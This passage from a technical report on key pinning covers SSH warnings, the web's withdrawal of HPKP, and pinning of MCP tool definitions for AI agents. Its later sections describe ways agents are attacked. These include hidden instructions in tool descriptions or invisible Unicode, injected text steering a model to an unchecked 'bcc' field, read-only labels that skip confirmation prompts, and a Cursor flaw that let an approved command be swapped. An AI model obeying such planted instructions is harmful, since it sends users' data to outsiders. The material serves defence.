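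The 1% does not depend on the number of servers, which appears in both the numerator and the denominator. A user with 15 servers, roughly the average in Schechter and colleagues' data, would get three warnings every two years and face one attack every 67 years.

This estimate is limited by a lack of good measurements of key changes. Wendlandt and colleagues, who designed a system to track host keys, do not report how often the keys change. Two other sources give a rough idea. Neef and Wisiol observed 543 changes in 26 days in the fingerprints published by about 7,000 domains, or roughly one change per domain per year. Ylonen estimates that a company with 100,000 servers easily reinstalls 2,000 of them every day, which is 7.3 reinstallations per server per year, usually with new keys.

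| Basis for the rate of legitimate changes | Changes per year | Share of warnings that are attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative | 0.1 | 1 in 101 |
| Published fingerprints (Neef and Wisiol) | about 1.1 | about 1 in 1,100 |
| Reinstalled servers (Ylonen's estimate) | 7.3 | about 1 in 7,300 |

All three rows keep the invented attack rate. The second row is crude, because one domain can cover several servers and an owner can change a server's key without updating the published fingerprint. The third row describes very large companies, and users get warnings only from servers they revisit. Still, both figures suggest that 10% a year is low for many environments. The MCP registry entries that Bharti tracked also changed faster than that. A deployer who asked for a human decision on every such change would repeat the mistake made with SSH.

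### The attacker's side of the sum

Trust on first use looks stronger from the attacker's position. One user may ignore a warning, but an attacker who replaces a server's key for everybody will trigger a warning for every client that has connected before, and only one person needs to investigate and tell the others. Wendlandt and colleagues similarly assume that attacks will be either local or short, since people detect and stop larger ones more easily.

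If m returning users each check a changed key independently with probability c, the chance that at least one checks is 1 − (1 − c)^m. With 300 users and a 1% chance each, that is about 95%. Automated clients also help, because a job set to refuse changed keys does so every time, while people may start to ignore warnings. Failed jobs like those reported on the Argonne mailing list would draw attention to an attack, just as they did to GitHub's repair.

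This argument has limits. Gutmann's result suggests that c may be much lower than 1% in some organisations, and a user who checks also has to tell somebody who will act. More importantly, the argument does not apply to an attacker who picks one victim. An attacker who intercepts a single laptop's connection on a café's wireless network risks detection by only one user, and if that laptop has never connected to the server before, there will be no changed-key warning. Similarly, a provider that alters a tool definition for one customer has to get past only that customer's checks, rather than those of every client that kept the old definition.

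### Checking from several places

A client would be much harder to fool if it could compare the key it receives with the keys other clients receive. Wendlandt and colleagues built a system for this called Perspectives, which uses public servers, or notaries, in different parts of the internet. Each notary regularly connects to SSH and web servers, records the keys they present and signs the record. When a client meets a new or changed key, it queries several notaries for the keys they have recorded for that server.

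The client's decision depends on two thresholds. A key has a quorum if at least q of the n notaries currently see it, and its quorum duration is how long this has been continuously true. Under one suggested policy, a client gives only its standard warning if three quarters of the notaries have seen the key for more than a day, and a more severe one if the notaries' data suggest an attack.

Each threshold guards against a different attack. If someone intercepts the user's own network, distant notaries still see the real key, so the false one gets no quorum. This protects even a first connection, where trust on first use offers no protection. If the attacker controls the network next to the server, every notary sees the false key, and only the duration can reveal the attack. The client is then safe as long as the history it requires is longer than the attack has lasted.

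The duration rule also delays legitimate changes. An hour after GitHub replaced its key, all notaries would have agreed on the new one, but none would have been observing it for a full day. Notaries would not have helped against someone using GitHub's leaked key, because that key would have matched the one the client had stored, giving the client no reason to query them.

Notaries could nevertheless make warnings much more informative, which would give people a reason to read them. Suppose, again for illustration, that notaries cleared 95% of legitimate changes and no attacks. The administrator with 100 servers would get 0.5 false alarms a year instead of 10, and one warning in six would be for an attack.

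Wendlandt and colleagues used a modified SSH client at their university for nearly a year and found the added delay negligible. They calculated that one modern server could check more than eight million keys a day. But eleven years later, Ylonen knew of no deployment. In *DoubleCheck*, Alicherry and Keromytis proposed a related method in which the client itself fetches the key a second time by another network path, such as the anonymity network Tor. Ylonen objects that such methods rely on rules of thumb, which makes it hard to say how much security they add.

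Agent tools would pose an extra problem for notaries. An SSH server shows its host key to anyone who connects, but an MCP server's tool list can depend on the caller's permissions, so a notary without the customer's credentials might see a different list from the one the customer sees.

### Publishing fingerprints in DNS

A server's owner can also publish the correct fingerprint in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into network addresses, so that clients can look it up automatically. DNS has had a record type for this since 2006. The lookup is secure only if the domain also uses DNSSEC, an extension that signs DNS answers so that nobody can forge them in transit.

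Few owners do this. Between December 2021 and January 2022, Neef and Wisiol looked up one million popular domains and 136.5 million names from public certificate records. About one name in 10,000 had a fingerprint record. In the larger set, they found 10,378 names where at least one published fingerprint matched the server's actual key, and only 3,896 of these had DNSSEC. OpenSSH, the most widely used SSH software, has supported the records for nearly 20 years but does not check them by default.

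Published fingerprints also go out of date. In *Fix it*, Hennig, Neef and Mayer looked for German domains whose records did not match the server or lacked DNSSEC, and emailed 518 owners in March 2024. Removing undelivered messages and duplicates left 350 cases. About 27% of the owners had corrected the problem five weeks later. The study had no control group, so some owners might have corrected it without an email.

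The owners' replies partly explain the low figure. Of the 50 who answered, 16 did not consider the fault a problem, and seven could not fix it because an outside provider was responsible. Some owners removed the fault by deleting the records, so their users have to check fingerprints by hand again. A provider that publishes hashes of its tool definitions would likewise have to keep them up to date, and each hash it forgot to update would cause a false alarm.

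### Host certificates

A more thorough option for organisations that run many servers is to set up a certificate authority, an internal service that signs the host key of every server it approves. Each client stores the authority's public key instead of a separate key for every server. When a server presents its host key with a valid certificate, the client accepts the key, even on a first connection. If an administrator reinstalls the server, the authority signs the new key and users see no warning.

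This removes most of the legitimate changes from the base-rate calculation. It also makes strict checking practical. Many SSH programs can refuse every unknown or changed key without offering the user a choice, but Ylonen notes that this can cut off access and disrupt a business when an administrator reinstalls a server. Certificates avoid this problem as long as the authority issues them on time.

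Ylonen calls certificates a possible practical solution but has not seen OpenSSH's certificates widely used, mostly because good tools to issue and distribute them are lacking. They also do not work with other SSH software. Some financial institutions have used X.509 certificates successfully, but other organisations found the management tools too expensive for their many servers. An older alternative, copying all known keys to every client, works reasonably well for up to a few thousand servers.

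A certificate authority also concentrates risk, because anyone who steals its signing key can impersonate every server that relies on it. A client that trusts the authority also won't notice when a host key is replaced with one the authority has approved, a change that a client with a pinned host key would detect.

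## Pins declared by the provider: why the web withdrew them

An SSH client cannot distinguish a legitimate key change from an attack, because it has no list of acceptable keys from the server's owner. From 2011, browser makers let a site's owner declare the acceptable keys in advance. A planned change then causes no warning, which avoids most of the false alarms that SSH produces. This approach exposed a large interception of Google traffic in Iran. Browser makers still withdrew most of it by the end of 2019, mainly because an owner's mistake could lock visitors out of the site for months.

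### Any authority can vouch for any site

An intermediate certificate authority usually signs a web server's certificate, and a root authority signs the intermediate's, forming a chain. Browsers come with a list of trusted roots and accept any certificate whose chain leads to one of them.

Ristic (2016), in *Is HTTP Public Key Pinning dead?*, explains that this system is weak because any of hundreds of authorities can issue a certificate for any website. A site that carefully chooses one authority gets no protection from the others. Kranch and Bonneau (2015), in *Upgrading HTTPS in Mid-Air*, cite a 2010 report that government agencies could buy software for intercepting traffic with fraudulent certificates. They also list Comodo, DigiNotar, TrustWave and TürkTrust as authorities where breaches or improper certificates have come to light since 2011.

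Pinning limits which certificate authorities a browser trusts for a site. The browser stores hashes of certain public keys and accepts a connection to the site only if at least one key in the site's certificate chain matches. Browser makers first built pins into the browser, starting with Chrome in 2011, and later let sites send their own through HTTP Public Key Pinning (HPKP).

### How built-in pins exposed DigiNotar

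*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), a report by the security company Fox-IT, reconstructs a breach at the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar. An intruder entered DigiNotar's network on 17 June 2011 and issued the first fraudulent certificate on 10 July. On 19 July, a routine check showed that certificates did not match DigiNotar's records, and staff revoked the fraudulent ones they could find. By the end of July they thought they had contained the intrusion, but they had missed a certificate valid for every subdomain of google.com.

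For weeks in August, an attacker used this certificate to intercept traffic to Google. Many browsers ask the issuing authority whether a certificate is still valid, and DigiNotar's logs of these requests contained 298,140 network addresses, 95% of them in Iran. The usual check could not protect these users, because a trusted authority had signed the certificate and not revoked it.

Chrome, however, had a built-in list of the authorities that could sign for Google's domains, and DigiNotar was not on it. On 28 August, a Gmail user posted Chrome's warning on a Google support forum, and others soon reported it too. DigiNotar revoked the certificate on 29 August. A court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September.

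The pins stopped Chrome users from connecting to the impostor and alerted everyone else. In *Diginotar broken arrow as a tour-de-force of PKI fail*, Palmer (2011) credits them with uncovering the affair. According to Entrust's *HTTP Public Key Pinning* (2017), Chrome's pins also helped to find a certificate that TürkTrust had issued by mistake in 2012. Kranch and Bonneau say that Chrome's pins revealed most of the problems at certificate authorities since 2011, and that many earlier ones may have gone unnoticed.

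The DigiNotar attack supports the argument that an attacker who targets many people risks detection by any one of them. But it also shows that detection can be slow, since the attack went on for weeks and reached roughly 300,000 addresses before anyone posted a warning.

Built-in pins protect even a first visit, but somebody has to maintain the list. Google could do this for its own sites because it also made Chrome. Other site owners had to email a Chrome engineer. In November 2014, Kranch and Bonneau found built-in pins for 271 domains (counting each domain together with its subdomains), 262 of which belonged to Google. Dropbox, Facebook and Twitter were the only other commercial companies actively using them.

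### The header, field by field

HPKP was meant to make pinning available to every site. Evans, Palmer and Sleevi (2015), in *Public Key Pinning Extension for HTTP*, set out its rules in the internet standard RFC 7469. The site adds a header, a line of information that the browser reads but does not display, to its ordinary responses. A typical one would look like this:

```
Public-Key-Pins:
    pin-sha256="(hash of a key in use)";
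    pin-sha256="(hash of a backup key)";
    max-age=5184000;
    includeSubDomains;
    report-uri="(address for reports)"
```

Each `pin-sha256` field contains the SHA-256 hash of a public key. An owner can pin the site's own key or the key of an authority higher in the chain. The hash covers only the key, so the owner can renew the certificate with the same key without changing the pin.

The browser ignores the whole header unless at least one pin matches the current chain and at least one does not. The pin that does not match is the backup, usually for a key that the owner keeps offline in case the main one is lost or stolen. Evans and colleagues advise owners to get a certificate for the backup key in advance, preferably from a different authority, and to practise switching to it.

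The `max-age` field gives the lifetime of the pins in seconds, here 60 days. The browser restarts the count whenever it receives the header again, so a regular visitor's pins do not expire. A value of zero deletes them.

The `includeSubDomains` field applies a site's pins to all its subdomains. Leaving it out can undermine the pins, because a browser may send the site's login cookies (the data that keeps a user logged in) to a subdomain without pins. Kranch and Bonneau found that an attacker with a fraudulent certificate could have stolen login cookies from Twitter and Facebook this way. But including the field can make subdomains unreachable. Suppose a company's main site and its shop subdomain use different keys and different pins. If a visitor goes to the main site first, the browser stores pins that don't match the shop's keys, and the visitor can't open the shop. The owner may not notice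 the fault, because the shop still opens for visitors who go there first.

The optional `report-uri` field gives an address where browsers send a report, including the certificates they received, when the pins do not match. With a second header, `Public-Key-Pins-Report-Only`, browsers send reports without blocking anything, so a site owner can test the pins before enforcing them.

On later visits, the browser hashes each key in the verified chain and looks for a match among the site's stored pins. If there is none, it ends the connection and gives the user no way to continue. Browsers may skip this check if the chain leads to a root certificate that somebody has added to the computer. Netcraft's *Secure websites shun HTTP Public Key Pinning* cites Dell and Lenovo, which shipped computers with added root certificates and the matching private keys. Anyone with those keys could impersonate any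 site to these computers, even one with pins.

HPKP still relies on trust on first use, since a browser has no declared pins for a site it has never visited. The risk is smaller than with SSH, because an attacker who intercepts the first visit needs a certificate from a trusted authority.

### Few sites used it, and many made mistakes

Kranch and Bonneau scanned the million most popular websites in November 2014, before the standard was final. They found 18 sites that tried to set pins, of which 12 did so securely. None was among the 10,000 most popular. Five had lifetimes of ten minutes or less, one left out the lifetime, and another pinned a hash that matched none of its keys.

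Use grew after that but stayed low. *Measuring the Rapid Growth of HSTS and HPKP Deployments* reports about ten times as much deployment as Kranch and Bonneau found, but this figure combines HPKP with HSTS, a header that tells browsers to use only encrypted connections. In March 2016, Netcraft found fewer than 4,100 certificates served with the HPKP header, or 0.09% of those in its survey. Between a quarter and a third of the sites (Netcraft gives both figures) had set the header incorrectly, leaving fewer than 3,000 certificates with working pins.

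The security researcher Scott Helme scanned the top million sites again in August 2016 and found 375 with HPKP and 76 with the report-only version. Qualys' *Is HTTP Public Key Pinning Dead?* (2016), a copy of Ristic's article, compares this with about 30,000 sites that used HSTS in the same scan. HSTS became a standard more than two years before HPKP, but that head start is unlikely to explain an 80-fold difference between two headers that site owners set in much the same way.

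Most of the recorded mistakes did not shut anyone out, because a browser ignores an invalid header and the site keeps working without pins. The dangerous mistakes were valid headers whose keys later stopped matching.

### How a site locks out its visitors

Suppose a site sets a pin lifetime of 60 days and then loses both its main and backup keys. It can get a new certificate within hours, but the browsers of recent visitors will reject the new key. The owner cannot remove the old pins from those browsers either, because a browser accepts a new header, even one with a lifetime of zero, only over a connection that satisfies the pins it already has. This rule prevents an attacker, but also an owner who has lost the keys, from cancelling a site's pins. HSTS avoids this problem because an owner can cancel it with any valid certificate.

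A browser that last visited the day before the loss will reject the site for another 59 days, while one that last visited 45 days before will do so for only 15. A short lifetime limits this damage but also reduces the protection. Somebody who visits every 30 days gets no benefit from pins that last two weeks, because they expire before each visit. Netcraft describes three sites that made very different choices:

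| Site, March 2016 | Keys pinned | Lifetime | Who could still impersonate it while the pins lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | The root keys of two authorities | 5 minutes | Anyone with a fraudulent certificate from either authority |
| Mozilla's support site | Two keys of one authority, DigiCert | 15 days | Anyone with a fraudulent certificate from DigiCert |
| Pixabay, an image library | Its own key and its own backup | 1 year | Only someone with one of Pixabay's private keys |

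Netcraft calls GitHub's pins "practically toothless" because an attacker only has to wait five minutes after a user's last visit for them to expire. Pixabay had the strongest protection but also the greatest risk, since visitors could be shut out for a year if it lost both keys. Evans and colleagues suggested that browsers cap pin lifetimes at about 60 days. That would have shortened the lockout, but still left an online business without most of its regular customers for two months.

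A site that pins an authority's key avoids the danger of losing its own, but then depends on the authority's decisions. Netcraft warns that authorities may switch signing keys without notice. In 2017 Yahoo had to update its built-in pins because of changes involving the authorities DigiCert and Symantec. Ryan Sleevi, a Chrome engineer who co-wrote the HPKP standard, said that the old pins might otherwise have stopped working.

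There is less public evidence of accidents than the warnings suggest. Neither Netcraft nor the Chrome team's announcement of HPKP's removal names a site that locked out its visitors by mistake. One service, Cyph, deliberately used mismatched pins to block browsers from its server so that they would keep running the copy of its code they had already stored.

### Pins set by an attacker

HPKP could also harm sites that had never used it. Suppose an intruder takes over a site's server for an afternoon, obtains a certificate for a key that only the intruder holds, and sends a header that pins this key and a backup key. Every new visitor's browser stores these pins. When the owner regains control and restores the original key, those browsers reject the real site. The owner has to wait for the pins to expire or get a key from the intruder, who can demand payment for it. Two researchers presented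 this attack as "RansomPKP" at the Black Hat and DEF CON conferences in 2016.

Evans and colleagues note that someone can set hostile pins without breaking into the server, by tricking an authority into issuing a certificate and intercepting visitors' traffic, and that a domain's previous owner can set them too. A browser that already has the site's real pins will reject the attacker's certificate unless its chain matches them. Hostile pins were therefore most dangerous to sites that had set no pins, which was nearly every site on the web.

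### Withdrawal

The Chrome team proposed removing HPKP on 27 October 2017, two and a half years after it became a standard. Palmer (2017), in *Intent To Deprecate And Remove*, gives three concrete reasons besides low adoption:

- Owners cannot easily choose pins that are sure to work, because browsers and operating systems trust different roots and authorities change how they issue certificates.
- A site can become unusable.
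- An attacker with an improperly issued certificate can set hostile pins, although Palmer knew of no confirmed or even rumoured case.

Palmer had already warned of the second danger in the 2011 message about DigiNotar, saying that careless owners could "brick" their own sites, for example by pinning a key for a year and losing it after six months.

Chrome removed the feature later than planned. Palmer aimed to remove it in Chrome 67, expected in May 2018. Chrome for Developers' *Deprecations and Removals in Chrome 67* listed it as deprecated in that version, with removal expected in version 69. Chrome removed it in version 72, in January 2019, according to Keeler's *intent to unship* (2019). Keeler announced in November 2019 that Mozilla had switched the feature off in the development version of Firefox 72, calling it too risky to keep. Safari and Edge had never supported the header.

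Pins built into browsers remained in use. Keeler wrote that Firefox would keep enforcing its built-in list, which covered some Mozilla, Google, Facebook, Twitter, Dropbox and Tor domains. Chrome also kept its list, though Palmer planned to drop it once the browser required every certificate to appear in public logs. Maciej Stachowiak of Apple said Safari also used a built-in list.

Mobile apps can use pins in the same way. The company that publishes an app often runs the server the app connects to, so the company can include the pins in the app and replace them with an update. This is riskier than a browser list if users update slowly, because the company has to keep the old keys working until they do.

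Ten days before Palmer's announcement, Entrust, itself a certificate authority, had told website owners that HPKP was no longer a good idea. Chrome for Developers advised them to rely instead on Certificate Transparency, a system of public certificate logs. Keeler also points to CAA, a DNS record in which an owner lists the authorities that may issue certificates for a domain. Many more sites have adopted CAA, and a mistake in it cannot lock out visitors. However, certificate authorities check the record and browsers do not, so CAA would not have stopped the intruder at DigiNotar, who could issue certificates without following the rules.

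### Was the idea wrong, or only its rules?

Palmer's announcement started a long argument about whether HPKP could have been repaired. Sleevi thought the idea itself was wrong for the web, because a site's owner cannot know which roots a visitor's device trusts or how it will build the chain, and the parties that decide this do not coordinate with the owner. This is a strong objection to pinning an authority's key, but it matters less for a site like Pixabay that pins only its own keys. Visitors' access to such a site depends instead on the owner's backups.

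Phillip Hallam-Baker argued in the discussion that going offline would hurt most sites far more than an interception would. The available figures support this. Fraudulent certificates are rare and mostly affect large sites, as Netcraft notes, while every site has to replace keys from time to time. A small shop that set pins would therefore have run a real risk of losing its customers to avoid an attack it would probably never face.

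Ryan Lester of Cyph answered that HPKP was only ever meant for a few sites with special security needs, so low adoption did not show failure. He blamed the lockouts on the feature being hard to use. He first suggested limiting it to approved sites. Later he proposed that browsers accept pins only if the certificate contained a mark confirming that the authority had checked the owner's understanding of the risk. This would also have made hostile pins harder to set, since an automated authority could not add the mark. Another participant thought two years was too short to judge any web standard and pointed to the slow adoption of IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses.

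Palmer replied that Lester's proposal did not solve the problem of unpredictable chains, because even an authority might not be able to guarantee that a set of pins would work in every browser. He saw pinning's strictness as both its strength and its weakness, and wrote that "People don't want to brick their sites."

The built-in lists are the best evidence about why HPKP failed, and they suggest that its recovery rules were largely at fault. The lists block a connection just as strictly as HPKP did, yet three browser makers kept them. Stachowiak explained that Apple can correct its list through a separate update, whereas a site could correct its HPKP pins only over the connection that those pins were blocking. But the lists also show how hard it is to give every site a better way to recover. They covered a small number of sites whose owners could contact the browser makers directly, and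 no browser maker offered the same arrangement to millions of domains.

### What this means for a tool publisher's key

Agents face a similar problem if their clients pin the key that a publisher uses to sign its tools. Suppose 5,000 clients pin the key of a company that publishes an email tool. The company may eventually replace that key, lose it or have it stolen, and each case needs a different response.

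Replacing a key is easiest when the company plans it. The company can sign the new key with the old one and keep both valid for a while, so that clients receive the new key before the company retires the old one. If the company loses the old key without preparing, every client will reject its next release. It can prevent this by storing a second key elsewhere and having clients pin that key from the beginning.

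Theft is harder to deal with, because the thief's releases will match the pin. The company has to remove the stolen key from 5,000 clients' pins before the thief uses it to remove the company's own keys. HPKP had no good defense against this, because any connection that satisfied the current pins could replace the whole set. Someone with the everyday key and control of the server could therefore lock out the owner. A safer rule would let the everyday key sign releases but require the offline key for any change to the pins.

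An expiry date limits the damage if the company loses both keys, and agents can use pins with much shorter lifetimes than websites could. A client that contacts a tool every day can renew its pin each time, so a one-week lifetime gives continuous protection and limits a lockout to a week. However, an attacker could block the client's connection until the pin expires and then present a new key as if at first contact. The client should therefore not accept a new key automatically after expiry. It can ask the deployer to confirm the key through a channel that does not depend on the old one, as GitHub's users could do on its website when its SSH key changed.

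## Pinning tool definitions and deciding when to ask again

A client can detect changes signed with a publisher's usual key by pinning the tool definition itself. This does not require the publisher's cooperation or a key that could be lost. Software can easily compare the current definition with the pinned one, but deciding which differences should interrupt a person is much harder.

### The comparison, step by step

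A client can run the whole check in six steps:

1. Fetch the complete tool list. A server may split a long list into pages, and McCaffrey (2026), in *TTL for List Results*, notes that a list that changes between pages can produce gaps or duplicates. The client should therefore fetch it again from the beginning before concluding that a tool has gone.
2. Write each definition in a canonical form, meaning one fixed way of writing the same data. MCP uses the text format JSON, in which field order and spacing carry no meaning. Sorting the field names and removing optional spaces gives equivalent definitions the same hash.
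3. Hash each definition separately, so that one changed tool does not raise an alarm about forty others.
4. Store the hash and the full text under the server's address (or its start command, for a local server), the tool's name and the account in use. Two servers can offer tools with the same name, and one server may offer different tools to different accounts.
5. Repeat the first three steps whenever the client fetches the list again, and compare the hashes before the model reads the new definitions.
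6. If a hash differs, block the tool, ask the deployer, or accept the new definition and store its hash.

The client needs the full text to show the deployer exactly what changed.

The canonical form should keep everything the model can read. Some Unicode characters are invisible on screen, and attackers can hide instructions in them. A client that stripped these characters before hashing would miss the attack.

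### Which fields the pin must cover

On Monday, the company's email tool had this input schema:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "to":      { "type": "string" },
    "subject": { "type": "string" },
    "body":    { "type": "string" }
  },
  "required": ["to", "subject", "body"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The last setting makes the tool reject any field that the schema does not list. On Friday, the provider adds an optional field, `"bcc": { "type": "string" }`, without changing the tool's name or description. This changes the hash of the whole definition but not a hash of the description alone.

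The new `bcc` field is a risk even if the provider is honest. Suppose the company lets its agent write only to known customers and enforces this by checking the `to` field. That check covers every recipient on Monday, but on Friday, instructions hidden in a customer's letter could cause the model to put an outside address in `bcc`, which nobody checks. A dishonest provider could put the same instructions in the field's description, which is part of the schema.

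The other fields that the Model Context Protocol specification lists for a tool also matter:

| Field | What a change could do |
|---|---|
| `description` | Give the model new instructions |
| `inputSchema` | Let the agent send new fields or new values |
| `outputSchema` | Change which results the client accepts as valid |
| `annotations` | Relabel a tool that deletes data as read-only |
| `title`, `icons` | Make the tool look like a different one to the user |

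Annotations are labels in which a server describes how its own tool behaves. Under the specification, clients must not trust them unless they trust the server. But Claude can run tools labelled read-only without asking for confirmation each time, according to Anthropic's review criteria for its directory of connectors (MCP servers that users can add to Claude). A server could therefore stop the prompts for an approved tool by adding this label.

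A server can also give the model instructions that don't belong to any single tool. ChatGPT has read these server-wide instructions since May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog*. A client that uses them needs to hash them separately.

### What the July 2026 revision of MCP changed

The version of MCP released on 28 July 2026 makes tool lists easier to compare. Servers should now return tools in the same order each time. This revision also introduced the ban on lists that vary between connections, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). A list also must not change as a side effect of other requests on a connection, which rules out the call-counting trick in the server that Fogel described. A hostile server can ignore the rule, and a single client can't prove a violation because a tool list may still change over time.

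Servers now send change notices only to clients that have opened a stream and opted in to that type of notice. They also include with every list how long the client may treat it as fresh. MCP's Python developer kit sets this period to zero unless the server's author sets another value, according to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*.

McCaffrey judges the risk of a malicious server setting a very long time to be minimal, because clients can ignore the value. A long time is even less of a concern for pinning, because a client that keeps using its stored list keeps showing the model the definitions that the deployer approved. Any new definition has to arrive in a new list, which the client can compare with the stored one.

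The specification still leaves the client to decide how to respond when a tool changes. Its advice to keep a person involved concerns individual calls. It says applications should show which tools the model can use and ask for confirmation before sensitive operations.

### What clients do when a schema widens

*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) examined eight MCP products on 30 September 2026 and found none that is known to ask for approval again when an approved tool's input schema widens.

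For the products they could run, the researchers built a server that changed its `read_file` tool mid-session. The new schema dropped a restriction on which files the tool could read and added a `webhookUrl` field for an address where data could be sent. The name and description stayed the same, and the server sent a change notice. The researchers then had each client call the tool with a value that only the new schema allowed.

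| Product | Evidence | Response to the wider schema |
|---|---|---|
| MCP developer kits for TypeScript and Python | Run | Pass on the call without asking |
| Vercel AI SDK, a developer kit | Run | The same by default; an optional check reports any change |
| VS Code, a code editor | Source code | Keeps the approval, which depends on the tool's name |
| Claude Code | Documentation | Refreshes the list; permission rules match tool names |
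| Claude Desktop and Cursor | Documentation | Could not be determined |
| mcp-scan, a security scanner | Run | No warning, because it hashed only the description |

This is good evidence about the products the researchers ran, but weaker evidence about the others, because documentation can differ from behaviour. An application built on the developer kits could also add its own check. Even so, a deployer should not assume that a client will detect Friday's `bcc` field. The scanner no longer helps with descriptions either, because its makers removed pinning in version 0.4.6.

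A Cursor project can include a configuration file that lists MCP servers, each with a name and the command that starts it. Cursor asked the user to approve each new entry. In *CVE-2025-54136*, Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) found that Cursor tied this approval to the entry's name and ignored later changes to the command.

An attacker who could edit a shared project could exploit this by adding an entry with a harmless command, waiting for a colleague to approve it, and then replacing the command with one that gave the attacker control of the colleague's computer. Cursor would run the new command without asking each time the colleague opened the project. The flaw received a severity score of 7.2 out of 10, according to The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025).

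Charikov and colleagues, who work for the security company Check Point, reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a fix on 29 July. In their tests of the fixed version, any change to an entry triggered an approval prompt, even an added space. This is safe but causes false alarms that a canonical form would avoid. The fix also covers only the command that starts a server. It leaves unclear what Cursor does when a running server sends a different tool definition, which is why Ameur and colleagues could not classify it.

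### What the platforms check

OpenAI and Anthropic each run a public directory of tools for their assistants, and they treat changes to listed tools very differently.

OpenAI used to freeze the tool definitions it had reviewed. In August 2026, the developer jbrodriguez changed a tool description after publication and found that ChatGPT kept using the old one, even after a reinstall. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, jbrodriguez was told that this was expected, because ChatGPT used a reviewed snapshot and any change to a name, description or schema needed a new version and another review. The snapshot protected users from changed definitions but not from changed code, because calls still went to the developer's live server, as a reply in *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission* explained.

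OpenAI has since replaced this rule with a daily scan, described in *Upload and submit your plugin*. Eligible changes go live once they pass automated checks. If a check flags a change, ChatGPT keeps using the approved definition, and the developer can fix the problem or appeal to a human reviewer. New tools stay unavailable until OpenAI approves them, so a server cannot immediately give every user's agent a tool for deleting code repositories.

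The developer of a listed connector can add, change or remove tools by deploying the change to the server, without a new submission to Anthropic. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing* added that there was no scheduled re-review and that Claude would pick up the new tools on the next connection. A reviewer does, however, have to approve a change to the tool names displayed on the directory page. Anthropic is stricter with plugins, whose files it hosts through the directory. It scans each new version and keeps serving the last published one until the new one passes.

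Anthropic's criteria for listing a connector in its directory forbid hidden instructions in tool descriptions, but a connector could meet them at submission and add such instructions a month later. Deployers who use connectors from this directory therefore have more reason to pin tool definitions themselves. OpenAI's scan reduces that need, but it applies the same checks for all users and may allow a change that breaks one company's rule about who receives its email.

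### How a compatible update can add authority

A client could check whether old calls still work after an update, as software developers already do, but that wouldn't tell the deployer whether the update is harmless or risky.

Ameur and colleagues give an example from Desktop Commander, an MCP server that lets an agent run commands on a computer. In version 0.1.34, its `execute_command` tool accepted a command and a time limit and rejected any other field. Version 0.1.35 also accepted `shell`, which chooses the program that interprets the command. The update was backward compatible because every old call still worked, but the same command can do different things in different shells. A deployer who had written a rule about which commands to allow in one shell could no longer rely on it, because the agent could now choose another shell.

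Let [S] be the set of calls that the old schema S accepts, and [S′] the set that the new schema S′ accepts. The update is compatible if every old call is still valid:

[S] ⊆ [S′]

For authority, the inclusion has to run the other way. Let V(a) be the set of values that an argument a can take under the old schema, and V′(a) the set under the new one. The update gives the agent no new authority if, for every argument,

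V′(a) ⊆ V(a)

Before the update, the only possible "value" of `shell` was that it was absent. Afterwards it could be absent or any string. The new set is not inside the old one, so the client should ask. The email tool shows how the two tests can disagree:

| Change to `send_email` | Do old calls still work? | Does the agent gain authority? |
|---|---|---|
| New optional `bcc` field | Yes | Yes |
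| New required `account` field | No | Yes |
| `to` accepts only addresses at one domain | No | No |

SchemaCaps, the rule that Ameur and colleagues propose, asks the deployer again about the first two changes and accepts the last without a question. Several details make it more reliable than this simple version:

- **Defaults.** Suppose the tool has an optional `reply_to` field, and its default changes from the company's address to an outside one. Both schemas accept exactly the same calls, but a call that omits the field now has a different effect. The rule therefore compares effective values: the value sent, or the declared default, or "left to the server" if there is neither.
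- **Undeclared fields.** A provider could add authority in two steps, by first letting the tool accept any unlisted field and then listing `bcc` in a later release. The second step adds nothing that the schema did not already allow. The rule catches the first step because it treats "any unlisted field" as an argument of its own.
- **Combinations.** A schema might require either an `id` or a `full_path`. If an update requires neither, each argument takes the same values as before, but a call with both missing is new. The rule does not try to resolve such cases and asks.

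Set inclusion is transitive, so if each silently accepted release adds nothing to the one before, even a long series of them adds nothing to the version the deployer approved. Ameur and colleagues proved this with Coq, a program that checks proofs. The proof assumes that the client judges each step correctly, which is difficult because no program can decide inclusion for every possible schema.

They tested those judgements on 600 artificial changes, 330 of which added authority. An earlier version of the rule silently accepted 27 of the 330. The repaired version accepted none of them silently, but it triggered questions about 123 of the 270 changes that added no authority. The mix of changes was artificial, so these results do not predict the share of unnecessary questions in practice.

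### How many questions each rule asks

Ameur and colleagues compared the rules on 604 releases of 39 public MCP server packages from January 2025 to September 2026. The packages were the official example servers and popular ones from other publishers. The researchers started each release, saved its tool list and compared it with that of the next release in the sample. A tool's input schema changed in 1,197 cases. Every old call still worked in 580 of these, and 412 of the 580 widened the schema.

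| Rule | Times the deployer must approve again | Compatible widenings missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pin the input schema and description | 2,004 | 0 |
| Pin the input schema only | 1,197 | 0 |
| SchemaCaps | 645 | 0 |
| Ask only if old calls stop working | 617 | 412 |

SchemaCaps and the compatibility rule trigger similar numbers of questions, but mostly about different changes. The compatibility rule triggers 617, all about updates that break old calls. SchemaCaps triggers questions about only some 230 of those updates, because many updates that break old calls only restrict the tool. Its other questions are about the 412 updates that widen the tool without breaking old calls.

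The releases also added 907 new tools, and every rule triggers a prompt for each one. Including these brings the total to 1,552 prompts for SchemaCaps and 2,911 for full pinning, so SchemaCaps' reduction relative to full pinning falls from 68% to 47%.

The number of questions also depends heavily on the server. For the official servers, full pinning would produce about one question for every three comparisons between releases. For the other publishers' servers, it would produce 8.3 questions per comparison, while SchemaCaps would produce 2.7. Many of these would be the same question repeated. One server for testing mobile apps added two file-path arguments to 37 tools, a change that a deployer could sensibly judge once. A client that grouped changes by release would spare its user much of this repetition.

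It is less clear how many of the 412 widenings matter. The researchers confirmed that at least 76 of them added or widened an argument that controls what the tool acts on, where data goes or how an action runs, such as `shell` or a web address. The rest include wider limits on ordinary fields, but also 129 cases in which a tool began to accept unlisted fields, and those are hard to dismiss. Two authors labelled the arguments separately and agreed on 84%, and a third settled the disagreements.

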